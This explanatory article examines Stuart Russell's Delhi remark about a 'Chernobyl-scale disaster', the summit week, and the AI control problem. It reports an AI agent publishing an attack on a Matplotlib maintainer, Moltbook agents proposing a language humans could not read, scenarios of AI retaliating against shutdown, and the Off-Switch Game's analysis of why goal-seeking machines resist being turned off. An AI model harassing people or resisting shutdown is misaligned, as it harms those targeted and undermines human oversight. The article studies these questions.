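# Stuart Russell's "Chernobyl-scale disaster" remark on AI regulation, Delhi, February 2026

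## What Russell said in Delhi and whose view it was

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the best-known advocates of government rules for artificial intelligence (AI). On 18 February 2026, at a conference in New Delhi, he said that the head of a leading AI company had privately described a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" as the best-case scenario for AI, because it would get governments to regulate the technology. The phrase refers to the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine.

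Russell's remark is part of a debate over whether governments will regulate AI before something goes badly wrong or only afterwards. Several companies are trying to build machines more intelligent than people, and some of their leaders say openly that such machines might cause human extinction. Russell says the companies keep building because each expects the others to, a competition usually called the AI race. His remark rests on four claims: that companies cannot stop on their own, that the machines may escape human control, that a large disaster would shock governments, and that shocked governments would write rules that work.

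The company head seems to have had in mind what people who study AI risk call a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI event that shows people a larger danger while there is still time to act. If people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, which researchers call loss of control, the event comes too late to be a warning, no matter how many people survive it.

Russell has spent his whole career in the field he now wants governments to restrain. He told Steven Bartlett in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) that he started on AI at school in England, began a doctorate at Stanford in 1982 and joined Berkeley in 1986. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook. He told the German business daily Handelsblatt (2026) that its first edition came out in 1994 and already had a closing chapter on what would happen if the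 field succeeded. He began to take that question seriously during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, and then turned most of his research to keeping very capable machines under human control. He is now president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He dislikes the label "sceptic" and told Handelsblatt that someone who makes sure reactors do not explode is not a sceptic about nuclear power.

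### Two summits in one week

Delhi hosted two AI summits with similar names that week. In *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns*, Hubenko and Kapoor (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW that the Indian government's India AI Impact Summit, a five-day international meeting, began on Monday 16 February. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened it at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. The Indian news broadcaster NDTV held the one-day Ind.AI Summit on Wednesday 18 February at the ITC Maurya hotel. NDTV's preview named the Startup Policy Forum as the event's partner and listed Russell among the speakers, along with the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, Chris Lehane of OpenAI and James Manyika of Google.

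Russell made the Chernobyl remark at NDTV's event, in a conversation with the broadcaster's AI editor before an audience of investors, founders and policy people. He also attended the government's summit, where he told the news agency AFP that for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026). NDTV caused some of the confusion between the two events. One entry on its live page for the day explained that its summit coincided with the government's, while another announced that NDTV was hosting the India AI Impact Summit, which was the government's event (NDTV, 2026).

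### The quotation and NDTV's summary of it

NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* gives the remark in two forms that do not match. Near the top, the reporter's summary says Russell told NDTV that "the only way world leaders could be jolted to act" on the ethics and safety of AI would be a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. A little further down, Russell is quoted directly. He said that nearly all the leading company heads have admitted an enormous risk to humanity, and that in private they say they wish they could stop. One of them had told him the scenarios were "so grim that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell then gave the reason: "Because that would get governments to regulate."

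The most obvious difference is that the summary attributes the opinion to Russell, while in the quotation he is reporting the view of an unnamed company head.

The summary also changes the logic, from governments regulating if the disaster happens to governments regulating only if it happens. Someone could believe the first and reject the second, for instance by thinking that a disaster would certainly move governments but that public pressure or a treaty might move them sooner. In defence of NDTV's reporter, the phrase "best case" does suggest something close to "only", because if the company head had thought that governments might regulate without a disaster, he would presumably have named that as the best case instead. But this is an inference about the company head, and nothing in the Delhi quotation supports the same inference about Russell.

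The company head's phrase "best case" also compared the disaster with outcomes he thought were worse. The summary leaves out that comparison, so the remark sounds like a prediction about politicians, though it was originally one insider's judgment of how bad the alternatives were.

NDTV's page has a third version, in bullet points labeled an AI summary, in which the disaster only "might prompt" regulation. This wording is more careful than the reporter's but still attributes the view to Russell. The broadcaster's video page, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, repeats the reporter's summary without the quotation, so a reader who saw only that page would not learn that a company head was involved. The Indian outlet Madhyamam mentioned the source of the opinion but described one man as "some executives".

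Even the direct quotations may not be word for word. The live page and the report print slightly different versions of Russell's sentence about what the company heads have admitted, which suggests that somebody tidied the transcript. The differences in that sentence are trivial, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single word of the Chernobyl sentence as printed.

The live page is more useful for what Russell said just before. He had been talking about chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, and he rejected the defence that the same product had helped many other people. He then told the companies to listen to their own conscience. His statement about what the company heads admit follows directly from that advice, so the story about the unnamed man was partly evidence that the people in charge already know what their conscience would tell them.

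### The same story before and after Delhi

Russell had told the story at least three times before Delhi, and he told it again afterwards. The other versions clear up some of the ambiguities in the Delhi quotation.

The earliest version is in The AI in Business Podcast's *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), a conversation with Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj. Emerj (2025) dates the episode to 27 September. The wording comes from a machine-made digest that doesn't identify the speakers in its extracts, though it does attribute the conversations with unnamed company founders to Russell. The interview with Bartlett followed on 4 December. In the same season, Damian Whitworth interviewed Russell for a newspaper article, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, which a blog later reposted. The latest version dates from the summer of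 2026. Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of *Noema*, quoted it from a podcast in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*.

| Telling | How the company head ranks the disaster | What it would bring about |
|---|---|---|
| The AI in Business Podcast, September 2025 | "his best-case scenario is that we have a Chernobyl-sized disaster" | it "causes the government to take this seriously" |
| The Diary Of A CEO, December 2025 | "this Chernobyl scale disaster as the best case scenario" | "the governments would regulate" |
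| Whitworth, late 2025 | "the best we can hope for" | "the only way we're going to get the regulation" |
| NDTV, February 2026 | "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster" | "that would get governments to regulate" |
| Gardels, summer 2026 | "he sees that as the best-case scenario" | "the only way there's going to be effective intervention" |

Russell's account changed little over a year. In every version, one company head ranks the disaster as the best case because governments would respond. The word "only" appears in some versions but not in the September extract or the Delhi quotation. Where it does appear, Russell usually makes clear that the belief is the company head's. Explaining the man's view to Whitworth, he said that only governments can stop the race, "but he doesn't think that's going to happen" without such a disaster. In the *Noema* version, the phrase is "So he thinks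 that's the only way". NDTV's summary is therefore a fair account of the company head's belief, but it attributes that belief to Russell.

Others have also mistaken the view for Russell's own. The publicity text for the Diary Of A CEO episode says Russell will reveal "why only a nuclear-level AI catastrophe will wake us up". Gardels quotes Russell on what somebody else thinks, then ends his essay a few lines later by hoping that Russell is wrong that only a disaster can save us.

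The fuller versions also explain the man's pessimism. Russell told Bartlett that he had "talked to the governments and they won't do it". The man's opinion therefore came, at least as he saw it, from having tried and failed to persuade governments, which gives it more weight than a hunch about politicians. In Whitworth's account, he worries about a Chernobyl-level event rather than hoping for one, and believes he would lose his job if he tried to slow down.

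It is much less clear what sort of disaster he pictured, because the details in these interviews are Russell's own. When Bartlett asked about a nuclear disaster, Russell answered that it would not have to be nuclear. Somebody might use an AI system to engineer a pandemic, or a system might itself crash the financial system or communications. Speaking to Whitworth, he added a war or civil conflict that starts because AI has influenced people's opinions. He estimated thousands or millions of deaths and a cost of several hundred billion to trillions of dollars. That range is very wide, although "Chernobyl-scale" suggests a specific size. Russell still called this the "small scale" outcome when he spoke to Bartlett, because he was comparing it with the loss of human control.

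One of Russell's scenarios fits the idea of a warning shot badly. He told Whitworth that AI systems might start such a disaster themselves, as "a form of retaliatory warning to humanity" when people try to shut them down. If AI systems could retaliate like this, people would already have lost much of the control that the warning is supposed to save. The idea better fits a pandemic that a terrorist engineers with an AI tool, because governments could still restrict the tool afterwards.

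### How much of it Russell believes

Russell may simply agree with the chief executive, as NDTV's summary implies. The best evidence for this is in Whitworth's interview. Whitworth reports the chief executive's view that such a disaster is the best anyone can hope for, then reports Russell adding that it would not be pleasant but is the only way to get the regulation. Read on its own, that line is an endorsement. But Russell could equally still be recounting the chief executive's view, and the paragraph goes straight on to what the chief executive fears. According to the digest of the AI in Business episode, Russell and his host both accept that serious governance probably needs some catalysing event. But the digest is a software-generated paraphrase of an hour's talk, and its wording is weaker than NDTV's, with "likely" instead of "only".

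A narrower reading has firmer support, because it rests on the one place where Russell explicitly agrees with the company head. Russell told Bartlett that the man "sees two possibilities as do I". One is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The other, which Russell described a moment later in his own voice, is "a much worse disaster where we just lose control altogether". Russell shares the view that the choice is between a smaller disaster and a larger one. He attributes to the company head the claim that governments have refused to act and the description of the smaller disaster as the best case.

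Russell's two possibilities are better read as describing where things lead if companies keep racing and governments keep standing by. Taken literally, they exclude regulation without a disaster, which would mean he has conceded the stronger claim. But in interviews from the same period he described other ways out, none of which needs a disaster first. Bartlett asked whether he would press a button that stopped all progress in AI, and he answered "Not yet", because he saw a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. He told Whitworth that the investment bubble had a 75 per cent chance of bursting, and that he hoped the world would use the resulting decade of respite to redirect the technology. He also said that a machine could be both superintelligent and safe, by a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" that nobody is currently following.

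The remaining possibility is that Russell repeats the story to shame governments into acting before the disaster comes. His other statements and his work fit this reading. In the Delhi report, the quotation leads into an appeal to governments to recognise the risks early and set acceptable levels for each kind of harm. Three weeks earlier, he had told Handelsblatt that developers should have to prove their systems safe. He had also proposed red lines for behaviour, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission or advise terrorists on biological weapons. He told Bartlett that he could have retired but instead works 80 to 100 hours a week to change the direction of things. This suggests he doesn't believe that only a catastrophe could make governments act, although campaigners do ask for things they doubt they will get.

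Still, Russell doesn't give shame, or anything else, as his motive in any of the five tellings. According to the live page, his remarks about the company heads in Delhi began as advice to companies, which also complicates that explanation. He comes closest to explaining himself in the *Noema* piece, where he describes the company heads' public calls for a collective halt as "signaling to the government" that it should step in. If he understands their public statements that way, it would be natural for him to pass on a private one for the same purpose.

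On balance, the evidence suggests that Russell shares the company head's framing of a choice between two disasters and uses the company head's despair as an argument for acting now. He may well share some of that despair. The claim that he believes only a disaster can bring regulation goes much further, and it depends on one ambiguous line in Whitworth's interview and a literal reading of three words he said to Bartlett.

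None of this can show that the private conversation went as Russell describes it. "I won't say which one", he told Whitworth, and he has not named the man in any version. Without a name, nobody can ask the man whether he said it, meant it seriously, or has since changed his mind. The five versions are similar enough that they probably refer to the same conversation, but this is not certain. They are consistent, but they all come from one witness. The company head may also not have been sincere, since telling a well-known campaigner in private that only governments can stop the race commits him to nothing.

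The company head may have said "Chernobyl" himself, or he may have described a disaster of roughly that size and Russell supplied the comparison. Russell always presents the comparison as part of the man's opinion, but he always paraphrases that opinion rather than quoting it, and nuclear power is Russell's own favourite source of comparisons. He asked Bartlett to imagine the chief engineer of a new nuclear plant who can't say how to prevent an explosion. With Whitworth, he used the acceptable yearly chance of a meltdown, one in ten million, to work out an acceptable chance of extinction. According to the biography in SCAI's *Stuart RUSSELL*, a Singapore government conference page, he has also worked with the United Nations on a seismic monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty.

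## How the remark figured in coverage of the summit week

The Chernobyl remark got little coverage in the week Russell made it. The only outlets known to have carried it are NDTV, Madhyamam and NewsBytes, all Indian. Readers outside India were much more likely to see what he had told AFP the day before, that governments were letting companies play Russian roulette with humanity.

### Three Indian outlets and a news agency

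Russell had said that a company head described a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" as the best outcome he could see. NDTV put the phrase in its headline and called it a warning, so anyone who read only the headline would take the disaster as the thing to fear. NewsBytes, like Russell, credited the opinion to a company head.

Besides turning one man into several, Madhyamam made two changes in its headline, which has Russell warning of a Chernobyl-scale disaster "without regulation". The headline reverses the order of events, since in Russell's story the disaster comes first and regulation follows. It also omits the unusual part of the remark, that an insider saw a disaster as the way to get regulation. Russell would probably accept the headline's claim, since Whitworth quotes him as saying that "without the regulation, we're heading towards a much bigger disaster", but that is the usual argument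 for regulating anything dangerous.

Madhyamam also reported Russell as calling Chernobyl a cautionary tale about secrecy, weak governance and ignored safety protocols. In NDTV's report, that description is the reporter's own background on the accident, not part of a quotation. The wording is so close that Madhyamam probably worked from NDTV's page. Russell may never have expressed this view in Delhi.

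None of the three outlets used the term "warning shot" or questioned the claim, for instance by asking an expert on regulation whether governments do write good rules after disasters. They treated it as a striking thing for a famous scientist to say.

Even NDTV ran a competing story from the same appearance, *We Are Losing Control*, which led with an AI agent that had publicly attacked a software developer and did not mention Chernobyl. The next day the Indian newspaper Kerala Kaumudi picked up that story instead, in *'Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge, published "hit piece" against developer'* (2026). An editor would have reason to prefer it, because the attack had already happened, while the Chernobyl remark was an anonymous man's opinion about something that might happen.

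AFP interviewed Russell on Tuesday 17 February, the day before he made the remark at NDTV's event, so the agency could not have reported it. Courthouse News ran the full text in the United States under the title *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Russell told AFP a similar story, saying that each of the main company heads "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, and that some of them had told him this privately. Either he did not mention the man who spoke of Chernobyl, or AFP's reporter left that out.

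The AFP interview was widely reported. Japan Today printed Forster's article for AFP under the same headline, and NDTV itself ran it from the agency's feed. Bove (2026) built a longer Fortune story, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, around it. The story appeared late in the evening of 18 February, Delhi time, so he could in principle have used the Chernobyl remark, but he took all his quotations of Russell from AFP. Coverage probably differed mostly because newsrooms around the world receive agency copy ready to print but have to go looking for an interview on an Indian news channel.

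Bove also compared the AI race with the Cold War, when the great powers stockpiled nuclear weapons for fear of falling behind. Russell uses this comparison as well as the Chernobyl one, and he wants both an agreement between rivals, as in an arms race, and inspection, as for a dangerous reactor.

Foreign readers happened to get Russell's Russian roulette sentence, which did him no great harm. In it he speaks for himself and says governments are failing in their duty. Those readers saw his own view, that governments should act now, but missed the company head's view that they won't.

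### Wooldridge's Hindenburg

A second disaster comparison did reach the international press that week. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned that the race to sell AI could end in a "Hindenburg-style disaster". The Hindenburg was a German passenger airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. Landymore, in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, quotes Wooldridge as saying that the fire destroyed interest in airships, which were "a dead technology from that point on". Wooldridge said the same could happen to AI after, for example, a deadly software update for self-driving cars, an AI-assisted hack that grounds airlines worldwide, or an AI blunder that bankrupts a major company.

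Wooldridge gave a prize lecture in London on 18 February, the same day as Russell's appearance at NDTV's event. The Royal Society's announcement, *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026), described chatbots that appear to be confident experts on anything, which makes it easy to believe that truly intelligent machines have arrived. CNN ran a segment under the Hindenburg phrase that day too, according to *AI Race Making a “Hindenburg-Style Disaster a Real Risk”* (2026), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's summary of the segment mentions China's progress and the spread of AI agents, but not what a disaster would do to the industry. The phrase seems to have served mainly as a vivid label, as "Chernobyl-scale" did for NDTV, but it lasted longer. New Zealand's public radio interviewed Wooldridge on 10 March about his warning, which RNZ (2026) summarised as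 a claim that commercial pressure could cause a disaster that derails the industry.

Wooldridge and the company head both blame competition, but they expect different outcomes after the disaster. Wooldridge expects people to lose confidence in AI and stop wanting it, without governments having to act, while the company head expects governments to step in and AI to survive under rules.

The disasters also differ in size, since Russell's scenarios begin at thousands of deaths and the Hindenburg killed fewer people than many plane crashes. If Wooldridge is right about how people would react, a far smaller disaster than Chernobyl might slow the AI race, because customers and investors would leave. Russell might well prefer that, since he hoped people would use any respite after an investment bubble burst to make the technology safer.

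However, AI might not be abandoned as airships were. Airships carried few passengers, who could soon cross the Atlantic by aeroplane instead. AI has thousands of uses, and a fatal fault in self-driving cars would not obviously deter people from using a chatbot to write software. Governments that want AI for economic or military reasons would also keep paying for it even if the public turned against it. Wooldridge's comparison works better for a single product, such as driverless taxis, than for AI as a whole.

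### What the government summit produced

The company head had told Russell that he had talked to governments and they would not act. Many of those governments were in Delhi that week for the India AI Impact Summit, which is some evidence about whether the company head was right.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke on Thursday 19 February. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported for TIME that the hall was more than half empty because organisers had restricted entry at short notice. Altman said early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, might be only a couple of years away. Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, within five years, compared with the five to ten he had given the year before.

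Altman also asked for a form of regulation. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, a review of the week by the think tank IAPS, reports that he suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI first proposed this in 2023.

It is hard to know how seriously to take such proposals. Perrigo described the executives as "in dealmaking mode" and mostly talking about India's potential. The journalist Karen Hao, author of a book about OpenAI, argued at the summit that Altman supports regulation only in its most cosmetic form, meaning voluntary standards. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, reported her criticism and broadly agreed. The IAEA proposal doesn't fit Hao's description very well, because a real inspectorate would go much further than a voluntary standard. But a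 company risks little by asking for one when the government it answers to has no intention of creating it.

The next day Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation and director of the White House's science and technology office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He wanted other countries to build their AI on American chips and models, and he presented this as a way for them to gain independence. But he also called regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account by participants from the American think tank. IAPS reported that China still favoured international governance but sent a smaller delegation than it had to the previous summit, in Paris. The Delhi meeting fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

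The summit's main product was the non-binding New Delhi Declaration. The Embassy of India in Belgrade published the full text as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). It contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "risk" or "safety". The signatories agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is important and that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects" better. They also recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". IAPS pointed out that the text does not mention frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, although the declarations from the first two summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, had covered it.

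Press reports give different numbers of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration. The final count is 91, made up of 89 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, which matches the official total of 88 in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, from India's public broadcaster. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and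 good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the European Union, leaving out IFAD.

The signatories include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A text that all of them could sign was unlikely to demand much. But the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, and Brookings took the US signature in Delhi as a sign that Washington may accept international cooperation as long as it stays voluntary.

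In a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, AI companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages that AI developers have neglected. Companies had promised considerably more in Seoul, where they undertook to define intolerable levels of risk and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. Russell asked governments for something fairly close to this in Delhi, except that in Seoul the companies set the levels themselves. IAPS called the new commitments a retreat, but acknowledged that the Seoul ones had achieved little and that several companies had never published the safety plans they had promised.

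Russell's reaction was warmer than his other statements that week might suggest. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes him as saying it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". He hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. People who attend summits tend to be polite about them afterwards, so this may overstate his optimism. But his hope for such a process suggests he did not think that only a disaster could move governments, as does his earlier statement to AFP that he was in Delhi because it helps when governments understand the issue.

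The summit gives the company head's pessimism some support. Governments heard that superintelligence might be two years away and responded with a document that doesn't mention risk. But the summit was a poor test of whether governments will regulate. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told TIME that companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so "you don't really need much of the rest of the world". If he is right, the outcome depends on whether Washington and Beijing regulate their own companies, which they can do without a summit.

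### Whether the summit abandoned safety

Brookings concluded that the summit had completed a shift in the international agenda from safety to getting AI adopted around the world. Brookings participants found the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". They also thought safety remained on the agenda as a practical matter of testing and standards, and mentioned the international scientific report on AI safety that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented in Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo, also writing for Brookings, were harsher. They saw a clear move away from governance and safety, and said organisers had shut civil society groups out of the main discussions while company heads were present. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but that it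 never reached the official outcome.

The fullest defence came from Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. He addressed the complaint directly in a podcast interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), saying that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events had dealt with safety and related subjects. However, his list of related subjects included access to AI and cross-border collaboration, so the figure is almost useless as a measure of attention to safety.

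His group's work gave him better evidence. Twenty-two countries endorsed its guidance note on what a national AI policy should cover. The group also designed a shared library of safety tests for countries with few resources, but did not get enough money to develop new tests. He said almost none of those countries would have supported a more prescriptive note. He acknowledged that two companies had declined to sign the frontier commitments, even though the organisers had kept them light.

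Ravindran mainly argued that discussion of AI in poorer countries should begin with how it could improve basic health care, schooling and government services for hundreds of millions of people. He thought it would be wrong to open with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". The auditor Rumman Chowdhury made a related point to TIME, praising the summit for making it respectable to talk about welfare and happiness. In his June interview, Ravindran agreed that new models able to find and exploit software flaws on their own had surprised people, but he still named "existential risk" as one of the two most overused terms in AI safety.

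Much of Ravindran's argument depends on that tiny percentage. Whitworth reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 per cent, which is 250,000 times higher. Ravindran may have meant his number loosely, and nobody knows the true one. But if the risk is close to Amodei's estimate, a health minister in a poor country has as much reason as anyone to want it discussed first.

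## The question of how to keep control of machines that think

The company head called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because he thought the alternative was worse and perhaps irreversible. Russell calls that alternative loss of control, and in Delhi he traced the worry to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. Researchers now call it the control problem, the problem of how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

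### What Turing argued in 1951

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, asked what would follow if thinking machines were possible. He gave the talk on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He thought the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He expected that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

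The two middle steps help to explain why the machines' lead would last. When a human expert dies, somebody else has to learn the subject from the beginning, whereas machines could keep what they had learned and pass it on. Russell quoted the beginning and end of the argument almost word for word but omitted these steps. NDTV's transcript also attaches "at some stage" to machines overtaking people. Turing expected that to happen quickly but gave no date for the loss of control.

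In the passage Russell quoted, Turing predicted that people would lose power and did not discuss how to prevent it. The passage doesn't support NDTV's statement that he was the first to ask how humanity could keep power forever over entities more powerful than itself. Turing also credited the earlier writer Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who destroyed their machines for fear of serving them. He came closer to Russell's question in another 1951 radio talk, which *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes at length. There he wondered where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did, and suggested keeping it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

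In his 1951 prediction, Turing gave no reason why the machines would use their abilities against people, and much of the later argument about the control problem is over whether such a reason exists. A machine could be much cleverer than any person and still obey, just as a chess program can always beat its owner without trying to control anything outside the game.

NDTV opened its report by saying that the world has no answer to what would happen if machines "start 'thinking'". Neither Turing's argument nor Russell's depends on machines being conscious, which is how many readers will understand "thinking". The danger depends on whether machines or people have more power. A system could out-plan the people trying to stop it without having any inner experience, and consciousness would not necessarily make it harmful.

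Russell is partly responsible for the confusion. In NDTV's other story from the event, he mentions emails he receives from AI systems that claim to be conscious and demand rights, and calls this "spontaneous behaviour". The emails are evidence of what these systems write, or perhaps of what their users ask them to write. People's ability to switch the systems off has little to do with whether the claims are true.

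### How far people steered the bots on Moltbook

Russell also told the audience that humanity already seemed to be losing control, and gave two recent examples. One was Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, which are programs that can carry out tasks for a person. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026. Russell said the agents were inventing their own religion, complaining that humans were watching them, and proposing to talk in a language people wouldn't understand.

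By the time he spoke, public reports had given good reason to doubt that the agents had come up with all this themselves. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that researchers at the security company Wiz had found a flaw that let anyone with some technical skill pose as any agent on the site. About 17,000 people owned the 1.6 million registered agents. One of the researchers said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts.

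Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people were steering the agents. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while repeated instructions from its owner should make the intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, then classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent human-influenced and the rest unclear.

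Li then looked for the first account to post on each subject that made headlines. The religion, a joke cult of crustaceans called Crustafarianism, came from an account with irregular timing. The manifestos against humanity came from an account in the unclear range, and they became seven times rarer after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. The secret language is the best of Russell's examples, because Li could not tell who started it and posts about it declined much less after the shutdown. Li did not trace the complaints about humans watching.

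The method is less precise than its percentages suggest. A faulty server can also make an agent post irregularly, and Li found no correlation between timing and other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. The main remaining check on the method is the shutdown, but Li describes what followed it in two conflicting ways. In one version, the accounts that people were steering came back first. In the other, the agents running on a schedule resumed before their owners returned. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), another study of the site, describes most of the agents as running by themselves but did not measure this.

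But an agent that posts on its own schedule may still be playing a role its owner wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that the underlying models have absorbed a great deal of Reddit and science fiction, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment with science-fiction themes. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The institute has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, so it had good reason to welcome real evidence of rebellious machines.

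Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that people are losing control of AI. It is better evidence of how readily people will connect thousands of badly secured agents to one another.

### What the Matplotlib agent's owner had told it

Russell's other, stronger example involved Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 Shambaugh rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take part in every contribution and he had reserved the task for beginners. The agent's account then published an attack on him that ran to about 1,100 words. Russell said in Delhi that "this was not something that any human being told him to do."

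The agent's owner came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reproduced the owner's statement and the agent's instructions in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and claimed to have sent the agent little more than replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file called SOUL.md, which defined the agent's personality, described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to let humans or AI intimidate it when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the owner did not know when that last instruction had appeared.

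Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The rejected code, the attack and a later apology all came within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But nobody can verify the owner's story, and the owner let the agent run for six more days after the attack. Gizmodo also noticed that, before the attack, the agent's blog had carried a post headed "Today's Topic" that looked like a template for someone or something to fill in.

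Russell was probably right that nobody ordered the attack. But the agent had instructions to push back, and its owner had told it to reply without asking first. NDTV's report of Russell's remarks mentions neither. The owner could have switched the agent off at any time. It went quiet around the time Shambaugh asked for that, and there is no sign that it resisted. The owner had control and didn't bother to use it, whereas the control problem concerns machines more capable than the people trying to stop them. Before the owner appeared, Shambaugh had argued that this distinction makes little difference to the victims, since one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people.

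### Machines that are unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell wrote with Hadfield-Menell and others, offers one way to fill the gap in Turing's argument. It argues that any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being turned off, even without the programmed instinct for self-preservation that some people had thought necessary. A robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee can't fetch it after somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch.

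Their remedy is to build a machine that pursues what people want but remains unsure what that is. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is u. Only the human knows u. The robot can act at once and ignore the switch, which it expects to be worth E[u], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. A rational human will then allow the action if u is positive and press the switch if u is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)].

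Suppose the robot believes that u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| What the robot does | If u is +10 | If u is −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the human | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Waiting is always at least as good as the better of the other two options. For any u, max(u, 0) is at least u and at least 0, so its average is at least max(E[u], 0). If the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, waiting is strictly better.

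This holds even when the robot expects its action to do good. If the bad outcome were −10 instead of −20, acting at once would be worth +2, but waiting would still be worth +6. The robot learns from the human's decision whether it was about to do harm, which is useful if it wants to help. If it instead treats being switched off as a random event, waiting loses this advantage.

### Objections to the off-switch result

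The proof assumes that the human always chooses correctly. If the human instead chooses wrongly with probability p, waiting in the example above is worth 6 − 14p, which is still better than switching off unless the human is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time. For a more confident robot, which gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1p, so it will ignore any human who errs more than about 2 per cent of the time.

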